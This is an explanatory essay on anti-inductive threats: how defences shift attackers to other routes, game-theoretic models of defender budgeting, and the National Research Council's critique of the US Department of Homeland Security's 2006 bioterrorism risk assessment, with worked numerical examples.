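# Anti-inductive threats: how defending against one attack route shifts attackers toward others

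## What it means for a threat to be anti-inductive

People who plan defences against deliberate harm usually start from the record of past attacks, much as engineers who plan flood defences start from the record of past floods. A flood wall does not change the likelihood of heavy rain, and engineers can calculate beforehand how much water it may push onto the opposite bank. But someone who means to rob a bank, hijack an aircraft or defraud an insurer may conclude that a new defence would stop them, and so do something else. The record of past attacks may then be a poor guide to future ones, because it dates from before the defence existed.

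Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, draw the same contrast between an earthquake or tornado, which strikes at random, and an attacker, who uses the defender's spending to work out where to strike. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, call uncertainty that comes from chance "probabilistic" and uncertainty that comes from an adversary "strategic". They show that the best way to divide a limited budget among vulnerable sites is different in the two cases.

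An attack route is one way of causing a given kind of harm, described by its general type of target, weapon or tool. The hazard distribution is how likely attackers are to use each route and how much harm each would do. A threat is anti-inductive when its pattern tends to stop holding because people act on it. Induction is reasoning from past cases to future ones, and a defender who uses past attacks to predict future ones, then builds defenses based on that prediction, gives attackers a reason to behave differently.

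### Where the word comes from

The term "anti-inductive" comes from writing about finance. Two readers, commenting years later, traced it to *Markets are Anti-Inductive*, a 2009 LessWrong post by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky imagines a coin of unknown bias that has come up heads nine times in a row. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating a probability from past results, gives the next toss a (9 + 1)/(9 + 2), or ten elevenths, chance of heads. In a market, the better estimate is about one half, provided that everyone else has seen the same nine tosses. Heads here stands for an above-market return, and traders who expect one will buy until the price has risen enough to remove it. Yudkowsky's real example is the Dow Jones index, which once tended to fall on Fridays and rise on Mondays, a pattern that disappeared after someone noticed and published it.

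Yudkowsky used "anti-inductive" only for markets. On his account, naive induction works for everything else in the universe, including falling apples, rising suns and human behaviour. Burglary and terrorism are human behaviour, so calling them anti-inductive uses the word more broadly than he did.

Others have used the term much more broadly. The blogger Scott Alexander, in a 2015 essay that the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2020) later carried, applies it to anything that "fights back against your attempts to understand it". That definition is too broad for attackers, who resist being stopped and are unaffected by a defender's understanding until the defender acts on it.

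A prediction about attacks can substantially change what attackers do if they learn of it. Brown and Cox describe a defender whose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they look too hard to carry out. The attacker therefore chooses the third. The attacks that the experts thought most likely now have a probability of zero, and better experts would not have prevented this.

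"Anti-inductive" also describes a different mechanism when applied to attackers instead of traders. In a market, many people race to profit from a pattern, and the profit shrinks as each of them arrives. Nobody profits in that way from most burglars in a street coming through the back door, so that pattern can last for years. It breaks only if householders fit better locks there and burglars then find it worthwhile to try the windows. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post made the general point that a market effect disappears only if someone can profit from it. Some well-known regularities offer no such profit and persist. For attackers, then, "anti-inductive" is a matter of degree, and how strongly it applies to a given threat is an empirical question.

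The end state also differs. Yudkowsky's traders turn a regularity into noise, whereas attackers who leave one route generally move to another, often for reasons a defender could have worked out, such as that it was the cheapest route left or that they already had the skills for it. An anti-inductive threat can therefore be quite predictable. Counting past attacks fails to predict it, so game theorists instead model an attacker who chooses after seeing what the defender has done.

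### The argument in four premises

Applied to attackers, the argument runs as follows.

1. Attackers who use a route have at least one other route within reach.
2. They notice the defence in time to change their plans.
3. They can afford to switch, and still want to attack once they have counted the cost.
4. The routes they switch to do about as much harm as the one they left.

Therefore a defence that stops one route completely prevents much less harm than the record of past attacks would suggest.

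Attackers can shift to another route only if one exists, so a defender who closes the only route to some harm ends that harm. The number of alternatives depends a good deal on what the attacker wants. Someone who wants to frighten a city has many more than someone set on destroying one particular building.

The second premise makes a threat anti-inductive rather than merely varied. Attackers who never learn of the defence keep trying the old route and failing, so past frequencies still predict what they will attempt. They can learn of it without any research, because those who fail but aren't caught learn from the attempt. In Narratives Podcast's *Anti-Inductivity with Suspended Reason, Quinn Lewandowski and Crispy Chicken* (2021), Crispy Chicken, one of the pseudonymous guests, calls a game anti-inductive if making a move leaks information that other players can use to improve their strategies.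 This definition fits the premise well, since a visible defence is such a move. A secret defence leaks less information, but it also doesn't deter anyone.

The third premise concerns how many attackers switch routes. Each route takes skills, equipment, contacts and time, and much of this is useless for anything else. A forger who loses the market for one document may be able to forge another within a week, but is unlikely to become a competent hacker. If switching takes more effort and money than the attack is worth to them, attackers stop, or they keep trying the defended route and fail.

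These three premises show that the record has become a poor guide to which route attackers will use next. To conclude that the defence has achieved little, one also needs the fourth premise, which people who object that attackers "will just do something else" often leave out. If the new route does a tenth of the harm of the old one, the defence has cut the harm by nine tenths, even if every attacker is still active.

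### Ways of responding to a defence

Criminologists use "displacement" to mean a rise in attacks by other routes, or at other places, times or targets, that a defence causes. Economists call this substitution, and have argued that hijackers and other terrorists switched to other attacks after airports installed metal detectors. A rise that follows a new defence isn't always displacement. If telephone fraud grows in the year after banks tighten card payments, the tighter controls may have caused the increase, or the fraud may have been growing anyway. Displacement is benign when attackers move to routes that do less harm, and malign when they move to routes that do more.

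Escalation occurs when attackers keep using the same route but modify it to defeat the defence. Diffusion of benefits is the opposite of displacement, and occurs when a defence also reduces attacks it did not cover. For example, burglars who hear that the police are watching one street may also keep away from the next street.

*Countermeasures & substitution effects in biosecurity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a finer list of how adversaries respond to countermeasures against biological weapons. Commenters call its author ASB. The post is undated, but another post from 11 January 2022 links to it. ASB's post opens with a remark from Ken Alibek, once a senior figure in the Soviet biological weapons programme, that an enemy who learns that troops have been vaccinated against one disease can plan to use a different one. ASB calls this *switching*. In *escalating*, the adversary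 alters the same agent to overcome the countermeasure.

ASB notes in a footnote that escalation may not be an outright defeat for the defender. An attacker who has to get around a countermeasure works under an extra design constraint, so the result may be less dangerous than what the attacker would have built otherwise.

The next mechanism on ASB's list can create a threat even if the defence fails or does not exist yet. Suppose that defenders look for a countermeasure to a weapon and do not find one, but an adversary who had no interest in the weapon notices their interest and starts developing it. ASB calls this *attention hazard*, combined with a bias in favour of offence. Even if the defenders do find a countermeasure, an adversary now working in that area may go on to develop a modified version. The adversary may also finish the weapon before the countermeasure is ready. A terrorist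 group would probably use it at once, while a state might store it for years, with a risk of accident or war until defenders catch up.

Here attackers move towards the route that defenders are working on, so strictly speaking this is not displacement. Brown and Cox describe an abstract version, the reverse of their five ranked attacks. An attacker who has no idea what would succeed attempts whatever the defender's analysis ranks first. The forecast then comes true even if the defender ranked the attacks at random.

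*Exposing conserved vulnerabilities* is the least obvious item. ASB gives the example of ten possible attacks. Defenders could quickly counter nine of them in an emergency but could never counter the tenth, and nobody knows which one that is. An adversary who picks blindly has a 10% chance of choosing it. If defenders research all ten in advance, they solve nine and reveal the one that has no solution. The adversary then picks that one, so the chance of the worst case rises from 10% to 100%.

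The arithmetic is right, but it generously assumes that emergency work on the other nine would have been fast enough to make the early research nearly worthless, and that the adversary learns what the defenders learned. Defenders who don't reveal their failures keep most of the advantage, so the example depends at least as much on publishing the research as on doing it.

ASB also describes an effect that works in the opposite direction from these four, *reduced appeal*, which is diffusion of benefits in the vocabulary above. Suppose an adversary has a programme working on two weapons, and defenders find a cure for the effects of one. The programme as a whole then looks less worthwhile, so the adversary abandons both.

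ASB gives the example of attribution, the ability to trace an attack to whoever carried it out. Better attribution makes biological weapons less attractive for assassination, sabotage and other uses that rely on ambiguity. It would do little to discourage a state that wants them for mutually assured destruction, because that state wants its enemies to know it has them. ASB expects most of the catastrophic risk to come from weapons built for that purpose. Still, a programme that loses some of its uses may shrink, and its more dangerous work may shrink too.

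Which of these effects dominates depends largely on how flexible the adversary is. The post describes ASB as having a vague impression that many Soviet scientists were extreme specialists, each devoted to one type of microbe. If that is right, escalation is a greater danger than switching, because specialists who meet a countermeasure will try to get round it rather than start a new career, and a bureaucracy that favours established departments may keep paying them to try.

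A commenter disagreed, arguing that switching is almost certainly much easier than escalating, since it can mean choosing something that already exists, while escalation requires difficult research. Another replied that what suits a programme as a whole may not suit the people who compete for its budget. The first commenter then conceded that the claim had been too sweeping and noted that the Soviet programme had done both. Both commenters had only general knowledge of the programme. Still, the exchange shows that "the attacker" in these arguments may be an organisation whose staff have jobs to protect.

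The same commenter raised a more basic doubt about whether all adversaries adapt. Many unconnected people who each get only one attempt may get past a countermeasure by luck, but they cannot learn from it. A scientist who causes an outbreak by accident is not choosing a route at all. For threats like these, the second premise fails, and the record of past cases remains more useful.

ASB concludes that defenders should be wary of narrow countermeasures and look for broad ones. The value of that advice depends heavily on an accurate estimate of how far attackers move, as a small example shows.

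### A worked example

Suppose that attackers have three routes to the same kind of harm. An attack by route A does 100 units of harm, an attack by route B does 60, and an attack by route C does 20. Of past attacks, 80% used A, 15% used B and 5% used C. Average harm per attack is

0.80 × 100 + 0.15 × 60 + 0.05 × 20 = 80 + 9 + 1 = 90.

A defender now finds a way to stop route A completely. Striking A out of the sum leaves 10, so the defence appears to remove eight ninths of the harm. That figure is correct if A's users give up, or if they carry on trying A and fail. If they all move to B instead, B's share rises to 95% and the average becomes

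0.95 × 60 + 0.05 × 20 = 57 + 1 = 58.

The defence has still helped. It has removed 32 units where the defender was counting on 80.

These averages must all be calculated over the same 100 would-be attacks. If A's users give up, only 20 of every 100 attacks still take place, and those 20 average 50 units each. A defender who divided by the number of remaining attacks would conclude that harm had fallen by less than half, when the total had fallen by almost 90%.

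The premises determine where the average harm after the defence falls between 10 and 58. Let *m* be the share of A's users who move and *h* the harm done by an attack on the route they move to. The average is then 10 + 0.8 × *m* × *h*. The first three premises determine *m*, and the fourth is about *h*. Suppose 90% of A's users have another route within reach, 70% of those notice the defence in time, and half of those have the resources to switch. Then *m* is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.315, and if they all go to B, the average is about 25. This is much nearer to the naive 10 than to the pessimistic 58, even though each premise holds for at least half of the attackers it applies to, because the shares multiply.

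Defence is still useful here even if every attacker switches routes. If the defender also stops B and all the attackers move to C, average harm falls to 20. Blocking one route after another keeps reducing harm as long as every remaining route does less harm than the one just blocked, though each defence takes resources to build.

Attackers who lose route A may switch to a more harmful one. They rank routes by their own aims, which may be money, publicity, revenge on a particular target, or the comfort of a familiar method. If A's users had wanted only to do as much harm as possible, had known of every route and had been able to use any of them, they would already have been using the most harmful one, and losing it could only have pushed them to something milder. Malign displacement happens when one of those conditions fails. For example, a route D might do 150 units of harm but take more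 skill than A, and nobody has used it because A was good enough. D does not appear in the record, so it could not have been predicted from an average of past attacks.

| What A's users do once the defence is in place | Average harm |
|---|---|
| All give up, or keep trying A and fail | 10 |
| 31.5% move to B, the rest give up or fail | 25 |
| All move to C | 26 |
| All move to B | 58 |
| All escalate, with a modified A that does 70 units | 66 |
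| All escalate, with no loss of harm | 90 |
| All move to D | 130 |

Stopping A makes matters worse only if *m* × *h* exceeds 100, the harm that an attack by A used to do. For route D, more than two thirds of A's users would have to switch, which is unlikely if D takes rare skills. If someone makes D easy, that many might switch, even though the record of past attacks hasn't changed.

Attackers may also give up, sometimes without the defence having beaten them. In one of Brown and Cox's examples, an attacker is choosing between two plans, and the defender is safest when the attacker can find out beforehand whether each would succeed, because only then does the attacker sometimes learn that neither is worth trying. A defender might therefore gain by letting attackers see how strong a defence is, although this also lets them look for a way round it. If news of the defence at A also persuaded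 half of the attackers using B and C to stop, average harm would fall to 5, which is lower than the figure the defender got by crossing A off the list.

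## Models of an attacker who chooses after the defender

Game theorists usually model this situation as a sequential game. The defender first divides a budget among the routes. The attacker then sees where the money went and takes whichever route still offers the most. In the simplest version the game is zero-sum, so the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses.

### Levelling the best routes

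Let *v* be the harm an attack by a given route does when nobody defends against it, and *r* the amount the defender spends on defending that route. Suppose each unit of spending removes one unit of harm. The attacker takes the route with the largest *v* − *r*, so the defender wants to make this largest value as small as the budget allows.

The three routes in the earlier example do 100, 60 and 20 units of harm. Suppose the defender has a budget of 70. Most past attacks used A, so the defender might spend it all there. That cuts A's harm to 30, and the attacker chooses B, which does 60. The last 30 units of the budget are wasted, because the attacker prefers B once A's harm falls below 60.

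It is better to spend 40 units on A, which brings it down to 60, and then split the other 30 equally between A and B, which leaves both at 45. C needs nothing, since an attacker who can do 45 units of harm has no reason to use a route that does 20. No division of the money brings the worst case below 45, because that would take more than 55 units on A and more than 15 on B.

The same steps work for any number of routes. The defender lowers the most attractive route until it matches the next, then lowers those two together until they match the third, and so on until the money runs out. If *L* is the final level, the defender has spent *v* − *L* on each route that began above *L* and nothing on the others. Here (100 − *L*) + (60 − *L*) = 70, so *L* = 45.

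Real defences often lower an attack's chance of success but leave the damage from a successful one unchanged. *Mathematical Appendix for Is This Paper Dangerous?* (2008), which restates an earlier result by the political scientist Robert Powell, shows that the defender should then equalise the harm multiplied by the chance of success across attack routes. In the paper's example, this leaves attacks by route A with a 45% chance of success and attacks by route B with a 75% chance. The attacker has no reason to prefer either route and picks one at random, so a defender who follows the rule should still expect some attacks by route A.

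Lowering the worst case takes more of the budget as the defender goes on. The first 40 units lower it by 40, from 100 to 60. Lowering it by another 40 takes 80 units, because the defender now has to reduce the harm from two routes. With ten routes that each did 60 units of harm, a budget of 70 would lower the worst case only to 53. How much a defender can achieve therefore depends heavily on how many routes are nearly as harmful as the most harmful one.

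It also affects how much a defender should spend on measures that protect every site at once. Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, extends the model to spending on borders, intelligence and counterterrorist operations, which protect every site if they succeed. In the example, once A and B are level, a measure that takes one unit off every route is worth two units of ordinary spending.

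Spending in proportion to risk is common practice, but it does badly here. If the defender divides the 70 units in proportion to the harm each route can do, about 39 go to A, 23 to B and 8 to C. That leaves A at 61, slightly worse than spending everything on A. Golany and colleagues show that proportional spending isn't the best plan against chance either, because the defender should then concentrate money on the sites where it achieves most.

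### When the attacker wants something else

The attacker and defender may rank routes differently. *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"* (Powell, 2009) shows that the defender should still make the attacker's best option as bad as possible for the attacker. If several routes are then equally good for the attacker, the attacker takes the one that harms the defender least, because the defender can add a little more defense to the others.

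The rankings can differ if the attacker dislikes risk. Qian, Haskell and Tambe point out in *Robust Strategy against Unknown Risk-averse Attackers in Security Games* that earlier models assumed attackers who care only about the average result, although studies suggest that terrorist groups are averse to risk. Suppose that the attacker's satisfaction rises with the square root of the harm done. After the defender has levelled expected harm from A and B at 45, this attacker strictly prefers B, which does less harm when it succeeds but succeeds more often. If the defender then moves about six units from A to B, the attacker still chooses B, and expected harm falls from 45 to about 39.

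This works only if the defender knows what the attacker wants. Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007), in *Choosing What to Protect*, drop that assumption. Their attacker observes the defences and knows how much each target is worth, while the defender has only a probability distribution over those values. Bier (2005), in a summary with the same title, argues that this uncertainty is why real defenders hedge. Nobody would spend a whole security budget on smallpox, however terrible an attack might be, because the attackers might lack access to the virus or fear for their own communities.

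A stranger result is that a target can be too secure. Suppose that attacks by A succeed half the time and the defender can do nothing more about it. Suppose also that attacks by C succeed only 10% of the time. The attacker will then choose C only if they value it at more than five times as much as A, and the defender puts the chance of that at 5%. Expected harm is

0.05 × 0.1 × 20 + 0.95 × 0.5 × 100 = 47.6.

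If the defender relaxes the protection of C until attacks there also succeed half the time, the attacker will choose C whenever they value it more than A at all. Say the chance of that is 40%. Expected harm is now

0.4 × 0.5 × 20 + 0.6 × 0.5 × 100 = 34.

Few officials would weaken a defence on purpose, but the same calculation is a reason not to strengthen it further. Bier concludes that money spent on protecting minor targets can do harm, because it may push attackers towards major ones. Occasional small attacks could be a sign that the defence is working.

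Owners tend to overspend when each target has its own defender. An owner who buys protection benefits if the attacker chooses another target instead, so every owner buys more than they would if one authority paid for all the defences and bore all the losses. Bier suggests that the US Postal Service may have shifted some risk onto private carriers such as Federal Express when it made the mail more secure. With a very large number of similar targets, a central defender should protect none of them, because each is so unlikely to be hit, but separate owners may still spend on protection.

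So far the attacker always attacks something. Bier also considers an attacker with an opportunity cost, meaning whatever an attack uses up or puts at risk, including expected losses from retaliation. In the running example, an attacker who needs to do more than 50 units of harm to make an attack worthwhile gives up if the defender gets both A and B down to 50. That takes 60 units, which is within the budget. If the threshold is 40, the defender would need 80 units. The best plan within the budget leaves harm at 45, so the attacker still attacks. A modest change in the attacker's opportunity cost can therefore determine whether there are no attacks or a steady run of them.

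Higher costs for the attacker can raise or lower the amount worth spending on defence. If harm and spending count equally, deterring an attacker with a threshold of 20 would take 120 units of spending, more than the harm prevented. At a threshold of 40, deterrence takes 80 units and is worth doing, and at 90 it takes only 10. On Bier's interpretation, the attacks of 11 September 2001 showed that al-Qaeda's opportunity cost was lower than people had believed, so defence spending rose.

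### Estimating the attacker's choice

Even these models usually assume that each side knows the other's aims and beliefs, or at least that both start from the same probabilities. Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, call that assumption unrealistic for terrorism, where both sides try to conceal their aims and beliefs. In their alternative, adversarial risk analysis, the analyst advises only the defender and treats the attacker's choice as an uncertain event. The analyst estimates the probability of each choice by modeling the attacker's decision.

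They give the example of a government deciding whether to put undercover marshals on all flights. Marshals would cut a hijacking's chance of success from 80% to 10%. The government rates each outcome from 0 to 100. A year without a successful hijacking rates 100 without marshals and 80 with them, because marshals cost money. A successful hijacking rates 10 without marshals and 0 with them. On these figures, marshals are worth having only if the chance of an attempt is above about 31%.

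To estimate that chance, the government sets ranges for how much the terrorists would value a successful hijacking and how likely they think it is that the hijacking would succeed and that marshals are aboard. Each random draw from the ranges produces one imaginary terrorist, who either makes the attempt or doesn't. The share who make the attempt is the estimated probability.

The terrorists cannot see the marshals here, so their beliefs depend on what they think the government is thinking, which depends on what they think the government believes about them. Rios and Rios Insua follow this chain until the defender has no more information to add. They then use a distribution that favours no answer and check whether the conclusion depends on that choice. The method still relies on guesses about attackers, but it makes them explicit so that other people can dispute them.

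### Attackers who choose badly

In nearly all these models, the attacker picks the best route without error. Sri Bhashyam and Montibeller, in *In the Opponent's Shoes*, compare that assumption with research on how people, and terrorists in particular, make decisions. They find good evidence that terrorists respond to incentives and change targets when security tightens. They find less evidence that terrorists judge their chances objectively, since some have a grandiose view of themselves and a distorted view of their enemy. They conclude that terrorists have "bounded rationality", meaning they pursue their goals with limited information and rough rules of thumb.

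An attacker's mistakes reduce the advantage of levelling but don't necessarily remove it. Suppose attackers pick each route with a probability proportional to what it still offers, a rule that Paté-Cornell and Guikema proposed. Rios and Rios Insua object that an attacker who maximises expected gain would always take the best option, but the rule is a reasonable approximation of one who often makes mistakes. Under this rule, average harm is about 45 if the defender spends all 70 units on A and about 40 if the defender levels A and B. The gap between the two plans is therefore about 5, down from 15 when the attacker chose perfectly.

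Some attackers may not respond to the defence. *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers* (Shan and Zhuang, 2013) models a government that may face attackers of either kind. In the running example, suppose that attackers who don't respond keep using A, B and C in the old shares of 80%, 15% and 5%. Against them, spending everything on A leaves an average harm of 34, and levelling leaves about 44. Against attackers who do respond, spending everything on A leaves 60, and levelling leaves 45. Levelling is the better plan only if more than about 39% of attackers respond.

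### Hiding a defence or announcing it

In Bier's model, a defender does at least as well by announcing its defences as by keeping them secret. An attacker who cannot see the defences works out what a sensible defender would have done and responds to that. The defender could therefore announce the same plan at no loss, and may find a better one by planning for an attacker who will see it.

In the running example, secrecy helps the defender only if the attacker guesses badly. An attacker who doesn't know where the 70 units went can choose between A and B by tossing a coin. Those routes originally did a total of 160 units of harm, so the expected harm is at least half of 160 − 70, which is 45 again. But an attacker who keeps using A, unaware that the defender has spent everything there, does only 30 units of harm.

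The argument changes if the defender cannot divide the defence. Suppose the defender has a single team that can block one route completely. If the attacker knows the team is guarding A, the attacker takes B and does 60 units of harm. If the defender instead chooses secretly and at random, guarding A with a probability of 62.5% and B the rest of the time, either route does 37.5 units of harm on average, and C is still not worth using. Bier gives the example of air marshals, who cannot be divided among flights. Hidden trackers in cars rely on the same principle, because a thief does not know which cars to avoid.

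Bier lists other exceptions. An attacker who doesn't know which targets are valuable may find out by seeing what the defender protects. Some hackers attack well-defended systems because they are well defended. Powell (2007), in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, studies a related dilemma in which a defender who spends more on a weak site makes it safer but may also reveal that it was weak.

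Publishing information about vulnerabilities, unlike announcing a defence, may help both sides find targets faster. *Mathematical Appendix for Is This Paper Dangerous?* models a government and a terrorist group that both search for weak points, where the government can fix any it finds. The better the government is at searching relative to the terrorists, the more cases there are in which publication is worthwhile. If the government is good enough at searching, the terrorists don't search at all.

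*Optimizing Department of Homeland Security*, which models how to divide national security spending, assumes that terrorists will notice any investment large enough to protect a whole country. In one version, the defender moves again after the attack, using earlier preparations, such as vaccinated health workers, to limit the damage.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people respond to announcements. *New study provides insights for counterterrorism management* (Richter, 2025) describes an experiment by Kyle Hunt and three colleagues with nearly 1,000 participants. Each played a pirate who wanted to steal treasure from one of two beaches, and received a statement from the island's queen about where she had placed her guards. The participants knew she might be lying. They then reported where they thought the guards were and decided which beach to attack, if either.

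Participants tended to attack beaches that they believed were unguarded. When they learned that the queen valued one beach more, they assumed, without being told, that she had guarded it. They were also more likely to stay away if they thought she had guarded both, whether or not that was true. Ordinary people therefore reason roughly as these models require. But switching beaches took a pirate no time, skill or equipment, so the experiment provides little evidence about how often real attackers would switch.

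### When the game repeats

Böhme and Moore (2010) study how a defender can learn from repeated attacks, using a model they call the iterated weakest link. The defender faces a list of possible attacks and can pay to block any of them. The attacker knows what each attack would cost and uses the cheapest one still open, if it is profitable. The defender can only estimate these costs and so may misjudge which attack is cheapest. In each round the defender may block more attacks, and the attacker moves on to the next cheapest.

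Their main example has 25 possible attacks, and a successful one costs the defender $25,000. The cheapest attack is expected to cost the attacker $15,000, the next $16,000, and so on. If the estimates of these costs are exactly right, the defender should block the 11 attacks that cost $25,000 or less, which leaves no attack worth making. The results differ when the estimates are uncertain.

| Uncertainty about attack costs | Defences, if the defender must buy them all at the start | Rounds with an attack | Defences bought at the start, if the defender can add more later | Rounds with an attack |
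|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

A defender who has only one chance to invest buys an extra defence as insurance when there is a little uncertainty, but buys none when there is a lot, because they are too likely to block the wrong attacks. A defender who can wait does better by blocking fewer attacks at first, then blocking others once the attacker reveals which ones matter. At an uncertainty of 1, this defender suffers more attacks than one who buys everything at the start, but gets a return on security spending of 52.8% instead of 31.2%.

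Böhme and Moore conclude that some security breaches are a side effect of sensible policy. They add that their model counts only the defender's own losses, so a policy that suits a bank may still be bad for its customers. In their example, each attack destroys only a fortieth of a million-dollar asset. Waiting to see what the attacker does would be much riskier if one attack could destroy the whole asset.

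In *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) prove a more general result about defenders who react to past attacks. The result may seem surprising, because these defenders rely on a record that attackers are supposed to make obsolete. Much depends on how the defender reacts. In the running example, if the defender always moves the whole budget to the route attacked last, the attacker can alternate between A and B, always using the route without the money, for an average harm of 80.

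Now suppose the defender starts with all 70 units on A but moves one unit after each attack towards the route the attacker just used. The attacker takes B 15 times in a row, which leaves the defender with 55 units on A and 15 on B. This is the levelled plan, and the defender has reached it without knowing how much harm either route does. However, the 15 attacks did 120 more units of harm in total than they would have done if the defender had started with the levelled plan.

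In Barth and colleagues' richer model, an attack is a path through a network of steps, such as breaking into one computer and then using it to reach another. The more the defender spends on a step, the more that step costs the attacker. The defender starts out knowing nothing about the network and discovers a step only when the attacker uses it. After each attack, the defender shifts some of the budget towards the steps the attacker used. The attacker can see how the budget is divided each time and need not be rational.

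They compare this defender with one who knows the whole network in advance and commits to the best fixed plan. The attacker's average profit against the reactive defender is higher by at most

*B*√(ln *n* / 2*T*) + *B*(ln *n* + *c*) / *T*,

where *B* is the defender's budget, *n* the number of steps in the network, *T* the number of attacks so far, and *c* a constant that depends on how hard the steps are to defend. With ten steps and *c* equal to 1, the gap is at most 14% of the budget after 100 attacks and less than 4% after 1,000. The reactive defender may even do better if the one with the fixed plan has misjudged what attackers want, or has spent money on attacks that nobody attempts.

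The result requires that the defender can move money around without penalty and can survive several attacks. Barth and colleagues say that reacting is a poor approach to catastrophic attacks, since there may be no next round in which to apply the lesson. The bound is likewise useless when *T* is 1. The defender also spends nothing on a step until someone has used it, so the first attack by each new route meets no resistance at that step.

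They also measure success by how unattractive the defended organisation becomes. They expect discouraged attackers to do something else, "such as attacking a different organization or starting a legitimate business". Both outcomes are equally good for the organisation, but anyone who cares about total harm would count the first as displacement.

### The same problem in machine learning

Researchers in machine learning have a general notation for predictions that change what they predict. In ordinary supervised learning, someone fits a model to data from a fixed distribution *D*. The model has adjustable parameters θ, and its risk is its average loss over *D*. *Performative Prediction* (2023) replaces *D* with a distribution map, written *D*(θ), which gives the data that will appear once someone puts the model with parameters θ into use. The risk that matters is then

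E[ℓ(θ; *z*)], with *z* drawn from *D*(θ),

where ℓ is the loss on a single case *z*. Changing θ changes both the loss on each case and the cases that turn up.

Here, θ is the defence plan and *D*(θ) is the distribution of attacks once the plan is in place. A planner who relies on the record of past attacks minimises harm over *D*(θ₀), where θ₀ is the old plan, but then faces *D*(θ₁), where θ₁ is the new one. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes this mismatch as the field's central difficulty and treats adversarial attacks on machine-learning systems as a special case.

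A plan is performatively stable if it is the best response to the data it produces. The levelled plan is stable if attackers divide themselves equally between A and B, because a unit of money then does the same good on either route. But a defender who repeatedly refits to the latest data may never reach that plan. If all the recent attacks used B, the best response is to defend B, after which all the attacks use A. Refitting converges when small changes in θ produce only small changes in *D*(θ), a condition that fails when attackers switch routes at the slightest advantage.

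### Putting a price on switching

The notation does not specify *D*(θ), so the modeler has to choose it. In most of the models above, attackers switch to another route as soon as it is even slightly better, and they lose nothing by switching. This assumption affects the best defense in the running example. Suppose that attackers are used to A, and that moving to B makes them lose the equivalent of *s* units of harm. They stay with A until B is better by more than *s*, so the defender can leave the harm from B higher by that amount and use the freed resources to defend A.

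| Cost of switching, *s* | Best spending on A | Best spending on B | Harm per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55 | 15 | 45 |
| 10 | 60 | 10 | 40 |
| 20 | 65 | 5 | 35 |
| 30 or more | 70 | 0 | 30 |

At a switching cost of 30, the best plan is to spend everything on the route that most past attackers used. This plan looked naive at the start of the section only because the attackers were flexible. A defender who knows *s* can calculate the best plan, but estimating *s* requires evidence about what attackers did when their usual route was blocked.

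## Risk assessments that treat attackers as chance events

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed its first bioterrorism risk assessment in 2006. Its analysts used probabilistic risk assessment, which multiplies estimated probabilities along a chain of events, and did not model the attacker as someone who chooses what to do after the defender has acted. Engineers had developed the method to study accidents at nuclear reactors. If a cooling pump has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and its backup then has a 2% chance of failing to start, the chance of losing both is 0.02%. Engineers don't have to consider whether improving one pump will make the other fail more often.

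DHS and the scientists it had asked to review the assessment disagreed sharply about whether the same calculation was appropriate for terrorists.

### How the 2006 assessment worked

The Department of Homeland Security sought to rank 28 biological agents by the number of deaths that terrorists might cause with each. The National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk* (2008) explains that analysts drew an event tree, a diagram that branches at each step of an attack. Its 17 stages included how often a group attacks, which of eight kinds of target it picks, which agent it uses and whether the authorities stop it. Each branch had a probability, which could depend on the branches before it.

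A scenario is a single path from the start of the tree to one of its tips. Analysts multiplied the probabilities along each path, multiplied the result by the expected number of deaths, and added up the results for each agent. One agent had 1,184 scenarios and another had 192,928. A typical scenario had a probability of around one in ten billion.

Some branches stood for things outside the attacker's control, such as whether the authorities intercept a shipment, and others stood for the attacker's own decisions. For both kinds, the analysts asked experts how likely each branch was. In the running example, this would mean taking the past shares of attacks as given, which makes the risk 80 for route A, 9 for B and 1 for C.

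### What the reviewers objected to

DHS had asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review the method. The council's committee reported in 2008 that treating terrorists' decisions purely as chance events was a fundamental problem. It argued that the probability of each choice an intelligent adversary makes "should be an output of analysis, not an input".

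The committee gave the example of a scientific discovery that completely changes the estimate of how much harm an agent can do. The number of deaths in the tree would change, but the probability that terrorists choose that agent would stay the same, because the experts had already fixed it. If route C turned out to do 200 units of harm instead of 20, the tree would still assign it 5% of attacks. New defences would also leave the probabilities unchanged. The experts' probabilities reflected past events, but terrorists look ahead and adjust their plans to any weakness they can see.

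The committee also objected to how DHS presented the results. DHS divided each agent's risk by the total, so that the figures added up to one. In the committee's hypothetical example, a set of improvements, including cheap detectors and quick quarantine, would cut the expected harm from every agent by two thirds without changing any of the reported figures.

This matters when choosing between broad and narrow defences. In the running example, A has 89% of the risk, B 10% and C 1%. A broad defence that removes two thirds of the harm from every route prevents 60 of the 90 units but leaves those percentages unchanged. A narrow defence that halves the harm from A prevents only 40 units but lowers A's share to 80%. An official who saw only the shares would conclude that the narrow defence had worked and the broad one had not, even if no attackers had switched routes.

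The committee also found a mistake in the formula for repeated attacks. If a group that has succeeded once has a 90% chance of getting away with each further attack, it will carry out ten attacks on average before the authorities stop it. The department's formula gave 1.25, and its corrected version gave 91. The committee thought even the right formula would have been of little use, because every probability in the tree would change after the first attack.

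The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* (2008) advised DHS not to base decisions on the assessment until it had fixed these faults, and offered several replacements. The one closest to the original keeps the tree, but at each branch where the attacker decides, the analyst works out which option would do the most expected harm and assumes the attacker takes it, instead of asking experts how likely each option is. Another is a game like those in the previous section, except that the defender moves again after the attack.

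### What the department replied

In response to a draft of the review, DHS (2008) said that the intelligence analysts who supplied the probabilities had first discussed terrorists' aims and decisions, so their figures already allowed for an intelligent attacker. Stephen Pollock, a member of the committee, had argued at a meeting in 2007 that this was possible.

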